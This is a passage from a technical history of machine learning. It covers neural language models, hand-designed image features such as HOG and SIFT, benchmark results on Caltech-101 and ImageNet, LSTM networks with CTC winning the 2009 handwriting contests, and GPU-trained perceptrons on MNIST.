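In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008), Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network on language without using probabilities. They took windows of 11 words from Wikipedia and made a corrupted copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. The network learned to score the real window higher than the corrupted one, which needs no sum over the vocabulary. They trained it on 631 million words and then used the same word vectors for tasks with little labelled data, such as tagging parts of speech and working out who did what to whom in a sentence. On the second task, the error rate per word was about 14%, compared with about 16.5% for an established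 method that parsed the sentence first.

Specialists in language processing had reasons to be cautious. They did not usually measure this task by error per word, and when Collobert, Weston and others published a longer study in 2011 using the usual measure, their network scored slightly below the best conventional system. In 2010, Joseph Turian, Lev Ratinov and Bengio found that adding word vectors improved existing systems, but that word classes computed with a method from 1992 helped at least as much.

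The largest gains came from Tomáš Mikolov, a doctoral student in Brno, in *Recurrent Neural Network Based Language Model* (2010). His network was recurrent, like ABBOT's, so it had no fixed limit on context and didn't need to be larger to use more of it. An average of several such networks had roughly half the perplexity of a Kneser-Ney model trained on the same text. A speech recognizer using them made about 18% fewer word errors on read newspaper sentences. On recordings of meetings, the reduction was about 5% compared with an n-gram model trained on much more text.

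Mikolov trained on at most 6.4 million words, and the largest networks still took several weeks to train. By 2010, there was good evidence that neural language models predicted better than n-gram models trained on the same text, but it was still unclear whether anyone could practically train them on as much text as n-gram models used.

### More text instead

Meanwhile, most of the field kept counting word sequences in larger and larger collections of text. In 2006 Google released a table of sequences drawn from about a trillion words of web pages. It contained more than a billion different five-word sequences that each appeared at least 40 times. The next year Thorsten Brants and others at the company described n-gram models, which are built from such counts, trained on up to two trillion words. They found that translation kept improving as the amount of training text grew.

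Counting n-grams looked sensible on the figures available then. The network of Bengio and colleagues had processed about 70 million words in total over five passes, which took three weeks. At that speed, one pass through a trillion words would have taken more than 800 years. Counting needs only one pass, and any number of computers can share the work. The 2003 experiment had also shown that longer n-grams became useful as the text grew, so an engineer with access to the web could expect steady improvement from a method that everyone understood.

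But enlarging its table could improve an n-gram model only up to a point. The model could not apply what it learned about "cat" to "dog", and as sequences got longer, the number of possible ones quickly outgrew any collection of text. The neural network was held back mainly by the price of computing, which was falling every year. Anyone who compared these two problems in 2007 could have seen that money and hardware would help the network more. But the best practical evidence they had was Schwenk's gain of less than one percentage point, which was weak support for abandoning a working system.

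Word vectors became common in 2013, when Mikolov, by then at Google, and his colleagues released word2vec. They removed the hidden layer, which had made Bengio's model more than a simple linear predictor. They also avoided computing the full softmax, either by using a tree, as Morin and Bengio had done, or by comparing the correct word with a few randomly chosen wrong ones. The program could learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. It didn't predict text as well as a full language model, but that wasn't its purpose. People downloaded the vectors and fed them into the classifiers they already used, often SVMs.

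## Why did photographs seem to favor hand-designed features?

Feeding ready-made word vectors to an SVM resembled how most researchers had recognized objects in photographs since about 2004, except that in computer vision engineers designed the measurements by hand. When a dog turns its head or a cloud covers the sun, almost every pixel in a photograph changes. The picture also contains grass, fences and other dogs, whereas a digit in MNIST sits alone in the middle of a blank square. An SVM that compared photographs pixel by pixel would find little in common between two pictures of the same dog, so engineers looked for measurements that change less than pixels do.

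### Counting edge directions

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs, of the French research institute INRIA, designed a widely used set of such measurements to find people in photographs. They described it in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), and engineers call it HOG. For a window 64 pixels wide and 128 tall, the program works in five steps:

1. For every pixel, it subtracts the brightness of the left neighbor from that of the right, and the upper from the lower. The two differences give the direction and strength of the change in brightness.
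2. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 across and 16 down.
3. In each cell, it sorts the pixels into nine ranges of direction, each 20 degrees wide, and adds up their strengths. Each cell is now a list of nine numbers.
4. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2, moving one cell at a time, and divides the 36 numbers of each block by their overall size.
5. It joins the lists for all the blocks end to end.

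Suppose a pixel's left and right neighbors have brightness 50 and 80, and its upper and lower neighbors 60 and 100. The differences are 30 and 40, the strength is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the direction is about 53 degrees. That direction lies between the centers of two ranges, 50 and 70 degrees, so the program splits the strength, adding about 42 to the nearer range and 8 to the other.

A block fits in 7 positions across the window and 15 down, making 105 blocks. The full description therefore has 15 × 7 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers, matching the count in the lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*. A linear SVM multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and reports a person if the sum is high enough. To search a photograph, the program repeats these steps at every position and at many sizes.

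Each step removes a kind of variation that doesn't matter. If the light doubles, all the differences double, and dividing by their overall size in the block cancels the change. If an arm moves by two pixels, most of its edges stay in the same cells. Dalal and Triggs varied each step and found that finely divided edge directions, fairly coarse cells and careful contrast correction all mattered. Their detector separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on an older set of pedestrian photographs from MIT, so they published a harder set with more than 1,800 annotated people.

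### Visual words

David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, in 1999. It describes a small patch instead of a whole window. SIFT divides a patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and adds up edge strengths in eight directions in each cell, giving 128 numbers. It measures the directions relative to the patch's main direction, so rotating the picture hardly changes the numbers.

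A photograph yields hundreds or thousands of SIFT patches, and an SVM needs a list of fixed length. Researchers solved this by borrowing from text search, where a program can often tell what a document is about from its word counts, without looking at the word order. A "bag of visual words" takes four steps:

1. Collect SIFT descriptions from many training photographs.
2. Group them around a few hundred or a few thousand typical patches, the "words".
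3. Replace every patch in a new photograph with the nearest word and count how often each word occurs.
4. Train an SVM on the counts.

One popular kernel compares two photographs by taking the smaller of their counts for each word and adding these up. If one photograph contains three words 5, 3 and 2 times, and another contains them 4, 1 and 5 times, the similarity is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

Counting visual words discards their layout, so a face with its eyes below its mouth would get the same counts as a normal one. In 2006 Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce restored some of the layout by counting the words in the whole picture, in each quarter and in each sixteenth. With a vocabulary of 200 words, these 21 regions give 4,200 numbers.

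Fisher vectors, which Florent Perronnin and Christopher Dance at Xerox's European research center applied to images in 2007, keep more detail than word counts. The program represents each word as a bell-shaped curve in several dimensions and records the average position of a photograph's patches relative to the curve's center and how widely the patches spread. In one dimension, suppose a word's center is at 10. Four patches at 9, 10, 10 and 11 give the same count as four at 12, 12, 13 and 13, but their average positions relative to the center are 0 and 2.5. With 256 words and each patch reduced to 64 numbers, a Fisher vector has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries. A linear SVM can separate categories well using these vectors and is fast enough to train on a million photographs.

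### Parts that move

A rigid template matches people and horses poorly because their shapes change as they move. In 2008 Pedro Felzenszwalb, David McAllester and Deva Ramanan built a detector from one coarse HOG template for the whole object and several finer templates for its parts. Each part can shift from its usual place, with a penalty that grows with the distance. If a wheel template scores 3 in its usual place and 5 a little to the side, and the penalty for that shift is 1, the detector uses the shifted position because its net score is 4.

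This detector doubled the best score for finding people in the 2006 PASCAL VOC, a yearly European contest, and beat the best 2007 results in 10 of 20 categories. Training it was a non-convex problem, because the program had to guess the positions of the parts while it learned the templates. Vision researchers still accepted the detector, which found objects better than its rivals, so non-convexity can't be the main reason they rejected neural networks.

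### The record of the hand-designed systems

Three benchmarks dominated the field. Fei-Fei Li built Caltech-101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, as a doctoral student. PASCAL VOC began in 2005 with 4 categories and had 20 from 2007. ImageNet, which Li's group started at Princeton in 2007, became the basis of a yearly contest with 1,000 categories in 2010. The ImageNet contest results below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the other results come from research groups' and contest reports.

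| Benchmark | Leading system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 2006 | SIFT words with layout, SVM | 64.6% correct |
| PASCAL VOC, 2007 | Several kinds of visual words, SVM, from INRIA | 59.4% mean average precision |
| Caltech-101, around 2010 | SIFT with sparse coding | over 75% correct |
| ImageNet, 2010 | SIFT and a texture measure, SVM, from NEC and two universities | 28.2% error |
| ImageNet, 2011 | Fisher vectors, linear SVMs, from Xerox | 25.8% error |

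Sparse coding describes each patch as a mixture of a few learned elements instead of a single visual word. Average precision is high when a system ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't, and the PASCAL score is the mean of average precision over the 20 categories. On ImageNet a system could name five categories per picture, and the organizers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

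All of these systems classified with SVMs or similar methods, and their designers chose the basic measurements by hand. A student entering computer vision in 2009 could see steady progress with SIFT and HOG but few, if any, convolutional networks on the leaderboards.

### Faces

Neural networks had done well at finding faces in photographs since the early 1990s. Régis Vaillant, Christophe Monrocq and LeCun used a convolutional network for the task in 1994. Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade at Carnegie Mellon built the decade's best-known neural face detector. Their network detected whether a window of 20 by 20 pixels contained a face. The program moved the window across the picture, then shrank the picture by a sixth and searched again to find larger faces.

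Collecting examples of non-faces was the hard part, since nearly anything counts as one. Rowley's group ran the half-trained network on scenery without people, added its false alarms to the training set, and continued training. They also made 15 slightly altered copies of each of about 1,050 faces. In 130 test pictures, their system found between 77.9% and 90.3% of the faces, depending on how many false alarms they allowed.

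In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that matched the accuracy of the best earlier systems and ran about 15 times as fast as Rowley's. It compared the brightness of neighboring rectangles and dismissed most image windows after a few comparisons. Engineers adopted it widely because speed mattered in cameras. In his 2008 talk *Deep Learning*, LeCun listed later convolutional networks that he said beat it, but he gave no figures. By 2010 Google was using convolutional networks to blur faces and license plates in Street View.

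Face detection did little to raise the standing of neural networks in the rest of computer vision. The task has a single category, and frontal faces vary little compared with chairs or dogs. Rowley's network also had some 16,000 positive examples, more than any single category in the later photograph benchmarks contained.

### Fifty green toys

In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) built a test in which systems could tell objects apart only by shape. They took 50 toys, 10 each of animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars, and painted them all the same green. Two cameras photographed each toy on a turntable from 9 heights and 36 directions, under 6 kinds of lighting. The resulting dataset, NORB, held 97,200 pairs of images. The systems trained on five toys from each category and had to recognize the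 other five.

On plain backgrounds, with 24,300 training pairs, a convolutional network misclassified 6.6% of the test images. The best SVM misclassified 12.6%, and only after LeCun and his co-authors shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and used one camera. Although an SVM's optimization problem is guaranteed to have a single optimum, training on the full images had not finished after several days, because the size of the problem grows with the square of the number of examples.

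They then pasted the toys onto cluttered backgrounds, with another toy near the edge, and made 291,600 training pairs. The network's error rate was 16.7%, and the SVM was impractical. In a 2008 talk, LeCun reported later error rates on a large version of NORB of 7.8% for a convolutional network and 43.3% for an SVM.

NORB is the best evidence from before 2010 that networks could learn to recognize objects from many viewpoints, but a vision researcher had three good objections to it. First, ordinary photographs come from one camera, and with one camera instead of two, the network's error rate on the cluttered images rose from 16.7% to 39.9%. Second, the SVMs in the test received raw pixels or a simple statistical compression of them, so the network had beaten a method that nobody in the field would have used on photographs. The test did not include SIFT or HOG-like features. Third, five toys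 are a small sample of a category such as trucks, no matter how many photographs there are of each toy.

### The collapse on Caltech-101

Researchers could compare neural networks directly with SIFT on Caltech-101, usually with 30 training images per category, and the networks did much worse. In a 2008 talk, LeCun reported 20% accuracy for a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. In another talk, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2009) reported 29.0% and compared it with the SIFT system's 64.6%, adding the comment "OUCH!"

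Ranzato, Huang and colleagues (2007), from the same laboratory, had raised the score to 54% by first training the network's layers without labels. Each layer learned features from which a second network could reconstruct the layer's input. The researchers then trained an ordinary classifier on the top features. This closed most of the gap, but a method that anyone could assemble from published parts still scored higher.

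One reason for the gap was a fault in the networks unrelated to data. When LeCun's group took a single layer of filters, averaged each filter's responses over regions of the picture, and classified the averages, 16% of the classifications were correct. Taking the absolute value of each response before averaging, a step called rectification, raised the score to 51%. Correcting the contrast before and after the filters brought it to 58%.

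The example of a thin dark line explains the jump. An edge filter might respond with −3 on one side of the line, where the picture gets darker, and +3 on the other, where it gets lighter again. The average of these responses is 0, the same as for a blank wall, but the average of their absolute values is 3. HOG never had this problem because it uses edge strengths, which are never negative. It also corrects for contrast. Dalal and Triggs had built both steps into HOG by hand, and the convolutional networks of the time lacked them.

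After these changes, filters learned without labels matched SIFT, reaching 65.0% against SIFT's 64.6% with the same kind of SVM on top. LeCun also noted that random, untrained filters "work as well as anything" once the network included rectification and contrast correction, which made it harder to argue that learned features were better. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in November 2011 but left unpublished for years, Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) observed that recent results suggested little gain from first training without labels.

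Meanwhile, hand-designed systems kept improving. Researchers at New York University, where LeCun worked, reported over 75% accuracy on Caltech-101 with a system based on SIFT and sparse coding.

### Too little data?

LeCun's explanation was that the benchmarks were too small. Thirty training images for each of 101 categories make only about 3,000 in all, while the network that he and his colleagues used on NORB had 90,575 parameters. Although he supported neural networks, one of his 2008 slides described the standard recipe of fixed features and a kernel machine as "the only architecture that can work with 30 training samples/class".

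| Benchmark | Categories | Training images per category | Better method before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | about 6,000 | Networks, narrowly |
| NORB, plain backgrounds | 5 | 4,860 pairs, of five toys | Networks, against SVMs on pixels |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 30 | SIFT with SVMs |
| PASCAL VOC, 2007 | 20 | a few hundred for most | Visual words, HOG parts |
| ImageNet, 2010 | 1,000 | 668 to 3,047 | Unknown: nobody entered a deep network |

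The networks did well where there were thousands of examples per category and badly where there were dozens, which fits a shortage of training images. The results fit a weakness on natural scenes almost as well, because digits, faces and painted toys are also visually simpler than photographs of chairs and sea horses, so the table cannot separate the two explanations. The rectification result supports both, because it shows that the networks were worse in one respect and that the defect was easy to repair.

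Other researchers had begun to doubt the benchmarks for reasons unrelated to networks. In 2008 Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo tested a deliberately simple model on Caltech-101. It used a bank of fixed edge filters, roughly like the first stage of the brain's visual cortex, and had no mechanism for handling changes in position or viewpoint. It performed about as well as the leading systems. They then made a test that looks much easier, telling cars from airplanes, with images of 3D models that they could shift, resize and rotate. As they increased the variation, the simple model's accuracy fell toward the 50% expected from guessing.

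People had picked the Caltech pictures from the web, and most show one object, centered and at a similar size. A system could therefore score well without handling the variation in position, size and viewpoint that makes recognition hard. NORB had varied viewpoint and lighting systematically four years before Pinto and his co-authors made this argument, which implies that NORB was the more informative test in this respect, even though its objects were toys. But they were not arguing for networks trained with backpropagation, and their result gave researchers no reason to switch to them.

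In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained an SVM to guess which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so each dataset had a recognizable style. Systems trained to recognize cars or people in one dataset usually did much worse on another. This weakened the case for hand-designed systems, whose leads might have come from years of tuning to particular datasets. It didn't strengthen the case for neural networks, which would have learned the same peculiarities, as ALVINN had learned to rely on the grass beside the road.

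Settling the dispute required a large collection of natural photographs with many examples per category, and Li was assembling one. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. She later said that before ImageNet, people "did not believe in data." Such doubts made sense when the accuracy of the methods in use leveled off after a few hundred images.

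Eleven teams entered in 2010 and four in 2011, and none used a deep neural network. The nearest thing was probably MIT's 2010 entry, Hminmax, whose name suggests a layered model of the visual cortex that stores templates instead of learning features by backpropagation. It had a 54.4% error rate and came fifth. The two SVM victories therefore say nothing about how a trained network would have done on the same pictures. Li, who had hoped for more than a drop from 28.2% to 25.8%, began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for any existing algorithm. (The drop is only a rough measure, because the organizers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests.)

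In 2012 the best hand-designed entry had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the year before, while the first deep convolutional network to compete had an error rate of 16.4%. Networks kept lowering the winning error rate, which reached 2.25% in 2017, the last year of the classification contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

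## How did LSTM networks win handwriting contests in 2009?

In 2009, an LSTM network that worked directly on pixels won three handwriting recognition contests, while hand-designed features still gave the best results on photographs. Alex Graves of the Technical University of Munich had developed the network with Jürgen Schmidhuber. The established method for handwriting recognition, as for speech recognition, was the hidden Markov model (HMM).

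### Joined-up writing

The digits on a check are mostly separate, so the Bell Labs check reader could generate many possible cuts and use LeNet-5 to score the pieces. Cursive is harder because the letters connect with no mark at the boundary. A handwritten "cl" can look exactly like a "d". A program that recognizes single letters needs them separated first, but separating them correctly requires knowing what they are. In Arabic, most letters join their neighbors even in print and change shape according to their position in the word.

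HMM systems avoided cutting. They typically moved a narrow window along the word and reduced each strip to a list of measurements. The HMM then found the most probable sequence of letters, much as a speech recognizer finds words in a recording. Graves and Schmidhuber objected in *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* that engineers had to redesign the measurements for every alphabet. HMMs also assume that each strip is independent of its neighbors once the state is known. Graves wrote in *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* that this assumption is often unrealistic for joined-up writing.

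Recurrent networks had played only a supporting role in earlier handwriting recognition systems. Standard training methods needed a label for every position in the input, and Graves explained in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* that hybrid systems used a hidden Markov model (HMM) to supply these labels. He wanted a single network that took an image as input and produced the letters.

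### The memory cell

The fading error signal is a serious problem for an ordinary recurrent network that reads a long word. If each step back halves the signal, about a millionth of it is left after 20 steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published LSTM as a remedy in 1997.

Each memory cell stores one number, its state. Three gates control the cell. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1 that the network multiplies by a signal, so 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets it through. At each step the cell receives the current input x, the previous outputs h of all the cells in its layer, and its own previous state s′.

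| Quantity | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i = σ(A₁x + B₁h + C₁s′) | Sets how much new content enters |
| Forget gate | f = σ(A₂x + B₂h + C₂s′) | Sets how much of the old state stays |
| New content | g = tanh(A₃x + B₃h) | Proposes something to store |
| New state | s = f·s′ + i·g | Combines old and new |
| Output gate | o = σ(A₄x + B₄h + C₄s) | Sets how much the rest of the network sees |
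| Output | y = o·tanh(s) | Passes the result on |

A, B and C are learned weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The formulas leave out constant terms.

The formula for the new state makes long memory possible. If a cell's state is 2, and its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0, the state will still be 2 after any number of steps. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 and nothing new enters, 37% of the state remains after 100 steps. Training sends the error signal back along the same route and multiplies it by the same forget gates, so the signal can last as long as the memory does.

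Later letters also help to identify earlier ones. For pen traces, which record the pen's position over time, Graves therefore used two LSTM layers that scan the sequence in opposite directions.

### Scanning from four corners

A scanned word is a two-dimensional image, so Graves and Schmidhuber extended the LSTM's memory to two dimensions. If a program had instead fed the image to the network one column at a time, shifting the word up by a single pixel would have completely changed the input.

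A layer starts in one corner, say the top left, and works through the image strip by strip. At every point it has already visited the neighbor to the left and the neighbor above, and it receives information from both. Each cell has a separate forget gate for each neighbor:

s = f₁·s₁ + f₂·s₂ + i·g

Here s₁ is the cell's state at the left neighbor and s₂ is its state at the neighbor above. The cell can keep information from the left and drop what came from above, or the reverse. Because this layer receives information only from the area above and to the left, the network uses four layers, each starting from a different corner, and combines their outputs.

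The network for Arabic town names worked in five steps:

1. The program cuts the image into blocks 3 pixels wide and 4 pixels high.
2. Four LSTM layers with two cells each scan the blocks from the four corners.
3. The program gathers their outputs into larger blocks and feeds these to an ordinary layer of six units.
4. The network repeats the scan on the smaller grid that results, with 10 cells per layer, and then once more with 50.
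5. It adds up the values in each column of the last grid, which leaves a sequence running across the word.

Most of the 159,369 weights were in the later layers, which covered small grids, so the network needed much less computation than one would expect from its size.

### Scoring every alignment

The final sequence has more positions than the word has letters, and the training data lists the letters but not their positions. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves, Schmidhuber and two colleagues published in 2006, trains a network without those positions. It adds a "blank" symbol to the alphabet to mark positions where no letter belongs. At each position, a softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities.

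Choosing one symbol per position gives a path, and multiplying the probabilities of its symbols gives the probability of the path. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Suppose there are three positions, the alphabet contains only "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 at every position. Writing the blank as a dash, there are eight paths:

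| Path | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a a | 0.216 | a |
| a a – | 0.144 | a |
| – a a | 0.144 | a |
| a – – | 0.096 | a |
| – a – | 0.096 | a |
| – – a | 0.096 | a |
| a – a | 0.144 | aa |
| – – – | 0.064 | (nothing) |

Six paths give "a". The most likely has a probability of only 0.216, but together they total 0.792. The network writes a double letter with a path such as "a – a", where the blank prevents the program from merging the two.

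Training reduces −ln 0.792 by raising the total probability of the correct text. For each symbol at each position, the error signal is the probability the network gave it minus the share of the correct total that comes from paths using it there. In the middle position, paths with an "a" contribute 0.6 of the 0.792, or 76%, but the network gave "a" only 60%, so training raises it. In the first and last positions, the share is 0.456 of the 0.792, or 58%, so training lowers "a" slightly. This pushes the network toward a single spike for the letter with blanks on either side, even though no one has marked where the letter is.

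Real words have too many paths to list. Over 50 positions, a ten-letter word without double letters has about 4 quadrillion, so CTC adds up their probabilities step by step. It writes the word with blanks before, after and between the letters, which makes 21 places. At each of the 50 positions, it keeps one running total per place for all the partial paths that have reached it. About a thousand totals replace the 4 quadrillion paths, and a similar pass from the other end provides the remaining totals needed for training.

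To read a town name, the program scored each dictionary entry by its most probable path, added the scores of different spellings of the same name, and chose the name with the highest total. The dictionary limited the possible readings, as the grammar of amounts did in the check reader, but unlike the check reader, the program did not need to propose cuts between letters.

### Tests before the contests

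In *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition* (2009), Graves, Schmidhuber and researchers from Horst Bunke's handwriting group in Bern compared LSTM with an HMM system on handwritten English sentences. They used the simpler version of the network, which scans a sequence in two directions, and gave it measurements chosen by engineers instead of pixels. Both systems had a 20,000-word dictionary and statistics on which word follows which.

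| English sentences | HMM, words correct | LSTM, words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pen traces from a whiteboard | 65.0% | 79.7% |
| Scanned pages | 64.5% | 74.1% |

The network made 42% fewer errors than the HMM system on the pen traces and 27% fewer on the scanned pages. Bunke's group had developed the HMM system, so the researchers had no obvious reason to run it badly. But they scored their own systems, which leaves more room for favorable choices than a blind contest does.

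The 2008 Arabic result came closer to a blind test. In 2007 the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) held a contest in reading handwritten names of Tunisian towns and villages. Each system had to find the right postcode using a list of 937 names. Graves and Schmidhuber were too late to enter, but the organizers agreed to score their network on the unpublished test images. It got 91.4% right, compared with 87.2% for the winner, a Siemens system, so it made about a third fewer errors. On names written by people in the United Arab Emirates, it led 78.8% to 73.9%. Most of the 13 contest entries used HMMs.

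Neither researcher could read Arabic, and they first trained the network on backward transcriptions because they forgot that Arabic runs from right to left. The network still learned to produce the letters in reverse order, with 17.8% of the characters wrong, compared with 10.7% after they corrected the mistake. An HMM would have had no good way to do this because it matches letters to strips of the image in order. The LSTM network could do it because its layers had processed the whole word from every corner before it produced the first letter.

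### The contests of 2009

Graves entered four contests at the 2009 ICDAR conference. The table gives the share of test items each system got right. The French results are those obtained with the largest of three dictionaries.

| Contest | Entries | Best LSTM entry | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic town names, scanned | 17 systems from 7 groups | 93.4% | 89.4%, A2iA |
| French words, scanned | 10 systems | 91.0% | 83.2%, UPV |
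| Farsi and Arabic letters | 4 systems | 91.9% | 91.3%, CMATER-JU |
| Farsi and Arabic digits | 4 systems | 94.9% | 95.9%, ECA |
| Arabic town names, pen traces | 7 systems from 3 groups | 95.7% | 99.0%, VisionObjects |

The letters and digits were two parts of one contest.

In the scanned Arabic contest, the LSTM entries took the top three places. The best of them had 583,289 weights and needed 153 passes through the training data at about three hours each, or roughly 19 days. It read a word in 0.37 seconds, while the strongest entry from A2iA, a French maker of check-reading software, took about 2.6 seconds. A2iA's entry relied on HMMs, but it may also have contained a neural network. *ICDAR 2009-Arabic handwriting recognition competition*, the report by contest organizers El Abed and Märgner (2011), cites a 1998 paper on a hybrid of HMMs and neural networks for cursive words. If A2iA used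 that design, a recurrent network beat an older kind of neural hybrid rather than a pure HMM system.

The Arabic contest also partly repeated an earlier test. Its main test set was the one from 2007, and one of the three LSTM entries had the same number of weights and the same first-choice scores, 91.43% and 78.83%, as the 2008 network. It was probably the same network, so Graves already knew that it would beat the 2007 winner, Siemens, which did not enter again. Still, Graves had never seen the test images, and the larger network's two-point improvement was new.

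The French contest is the strongest evidence. *ICDAR 2009 Handwriting Recognition Competition* (Grosicki and El Abed, 2009) reported that the contest's 10 systems read single words using dictionaries of three sizes. The test had 7,464 words from mailed letters. The UPV system, from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, came second with every dictionary size.

| Dictionary | LSTM | UPV | Margin in points |
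|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 98.4% | 96.5% | 1.9 |
| 1,612 words | 93.2% | 86.1% | 7.1 |
| 5,534 words | 91.0% | 83.2% | 7.8 |

The LSTM network made roughly half as many errors as UPV with every dictionary. Even the smallest margin is about seven standard errors if the two systems' mistakes are treated as independent. Graves trained the network only once, because the dictionary matters only when the finished system reads a word. The single network also beat the entry described in *The A2iA-Telecom ParisTech-UOB system for the ICDAR 2009 handwriting recognition competition* (2010), which combined three word recognizers with different features and models.

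The organizers of the Farsi and Arabic character contest declared Graves the winner for his result on letters. He led by only 0.6 points, but with 107,992 test images that lead is too large to be chance. On digits, his network came third of four. Graves used an ordinary classification layer instead of CTC because single characters need no alignment.

Graves clearly lost the contest on Arabic pen traces. VisionObjects, a French company that sold handwriting software, made about a quarter as many errors, and its faster system took 0.07 seconds per word while the LSTM entry took 1.4. Graves had tried one network that took in the pen coordinates and another that took in an image drawn from them, and both scored 95.7%. He thought that separate labels for the different forms of each letter, which he had used for the scanned words, would probably have helped.

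In every contest that Graves won, the organizers had already separated the words or characters, and in the word contests they also supplied a dictionary that contained the correct answer. Reading a whole page also requires finding the lines and words, which a separate contest at the same conference tested. The 2009 English comparison is a better measure of how well the network read running text, and in it the network still got about a quarter of the words on scanned pages wrong.

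### Who noticed?

Document analysis was a small field. According to El Abed and Märgner, more than 82 research groups used the Arabic database, but only seven entered the contest. The best score rose from 87.2% in 2007 to 93.4% in 2009, but would have reached only 89.4% without the LSTM entries, so the LSTM network accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. El Abed and Märgner presented the increase of more than 5% between contests as a very important result, which made the network look like part of a steady trend.

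Researchers outside the field also had some chance to notice. NIPS accepted papers on LSTM handwriting recognition in 2007 and 2008, with "recurrent neural networks" in their titles, so its reviewers did not reject all such work in the years when Hinton's group felt shut out. But the NIPS audience could regard handwriting as a specialty where neural networks had always done well. Designing the networks also still required expert choices. Graves acknowledged that they had considerably more hand-tuned parameters, such as layer and block sizes, than his earlier recurrent networks.

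Competitors began using LSTM networks within a few years. A2iA won the French contest of 2011 by combining three kinds of recognizer, one of which was, by most accounts, a multidimensional LSTM network. In 2013, entrants in a US evaluation of Arabic handwriting recognition used a modified version of Graves's cell and reported that it also worked better in their unpublished applications.

By 2015 the switch to neural networks was well advanced. Hermann Ney of RWTH Aachen University and Christopher Kermorvant, who had worked at A2iA, supervised Bluche's doctoral thesis, *Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Handwritten Text Recognition* (2015). The examiners included Thierry Paquet of the LITIS laboratory in Rouen and Enrique Vidal of UPV. All four institutions had lost to Graves's networks in 2009.

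Products adopted LSTMs later. Google's handwriting recognizer for phones continued to cut pen traces into candidate characters and search for the best combination, as the Bell Labs check reader had done. In 2019, Google engineers reported that an LSTM network trained with CTC had completely replaced that system and made 20% to 40% fewer errors in most languages.

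## What did a plain network trained on a graphics card show in 2010?

Graves's handwriting networks needed memory cells, gates and scans from four corners. In 2010, Schmidhuber and three colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, trained a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of network, on MNIST. Their paper, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), tested whether a big enough network of this kind could match the elaborate methods of the previous decade. They used no convolution and skipped the pretraining without labels that many researchers thought deep networks needed. They trained with ordinary backpropagation, adjusting the weights after every image. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, the lowest error rate published at the time.

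### The experiment

The training program repeated four steps:

1. It made a new deformed copy of each of the 60,000 training digits. It stretched or shrank them by up to about 20%, rotated or sheared them by up to 15 degrees, and added the elastic deformation that Simard and colleagues had introduced. It tilted 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7.
2. It showed the network the deformed digits one at a time, as images of 29 by 29 pixels, and adjusted all the weights after each one.
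3. It made the step size slightly smaller, so that over the whole run it fell from 0.001 to 0.000001.
4. It tested the network on the original, undeformed training digits.

The version that did best in the fourth step was then run on the official test. The network was almost never trained on the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues put training at more than 10¹⁵ weight updates per network, which for the largest one means about 1,400 passes through the training set and more than 80 million different warped digits.

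| Hidden layers | Units in each layer | Weights | Error rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23.4 hours |
| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44.2 hours |
| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 66.7 hours |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 114.5 hours |
| 9 | 1,000 in every layer | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 107.7 hours |

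The network with nine equal-sized layers did worse than the one with five tapering layers. It also did slightly worse than the one with four, even though it had more weights, so adding layers was not enough by itself. In the first four networks, depth and width grew together, so the table doesn't show which of them helped.

### Why nobody had tried it

A graphics card, or GPU, is a processor built to draw video game graphics. It performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits a fully connected network. In the first hidden layer of the largest network, each of 2,500 units multiplies 841 pixel values by its own weights and adds up the results. The units don't depend on each other's results, so the card can compute many of them at the same time. Several computers could not have replaced the card because, as in speech recognition, the weights change too often to divide the work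 among them.

Cireşan and colleagues measured the graphics card as about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. At that ratio, the 114.5-hour run would have taken about 190 days. They estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when LeCun's group first tested perceptrons on MNIST. The same run would have taken more than ten years on one of those.

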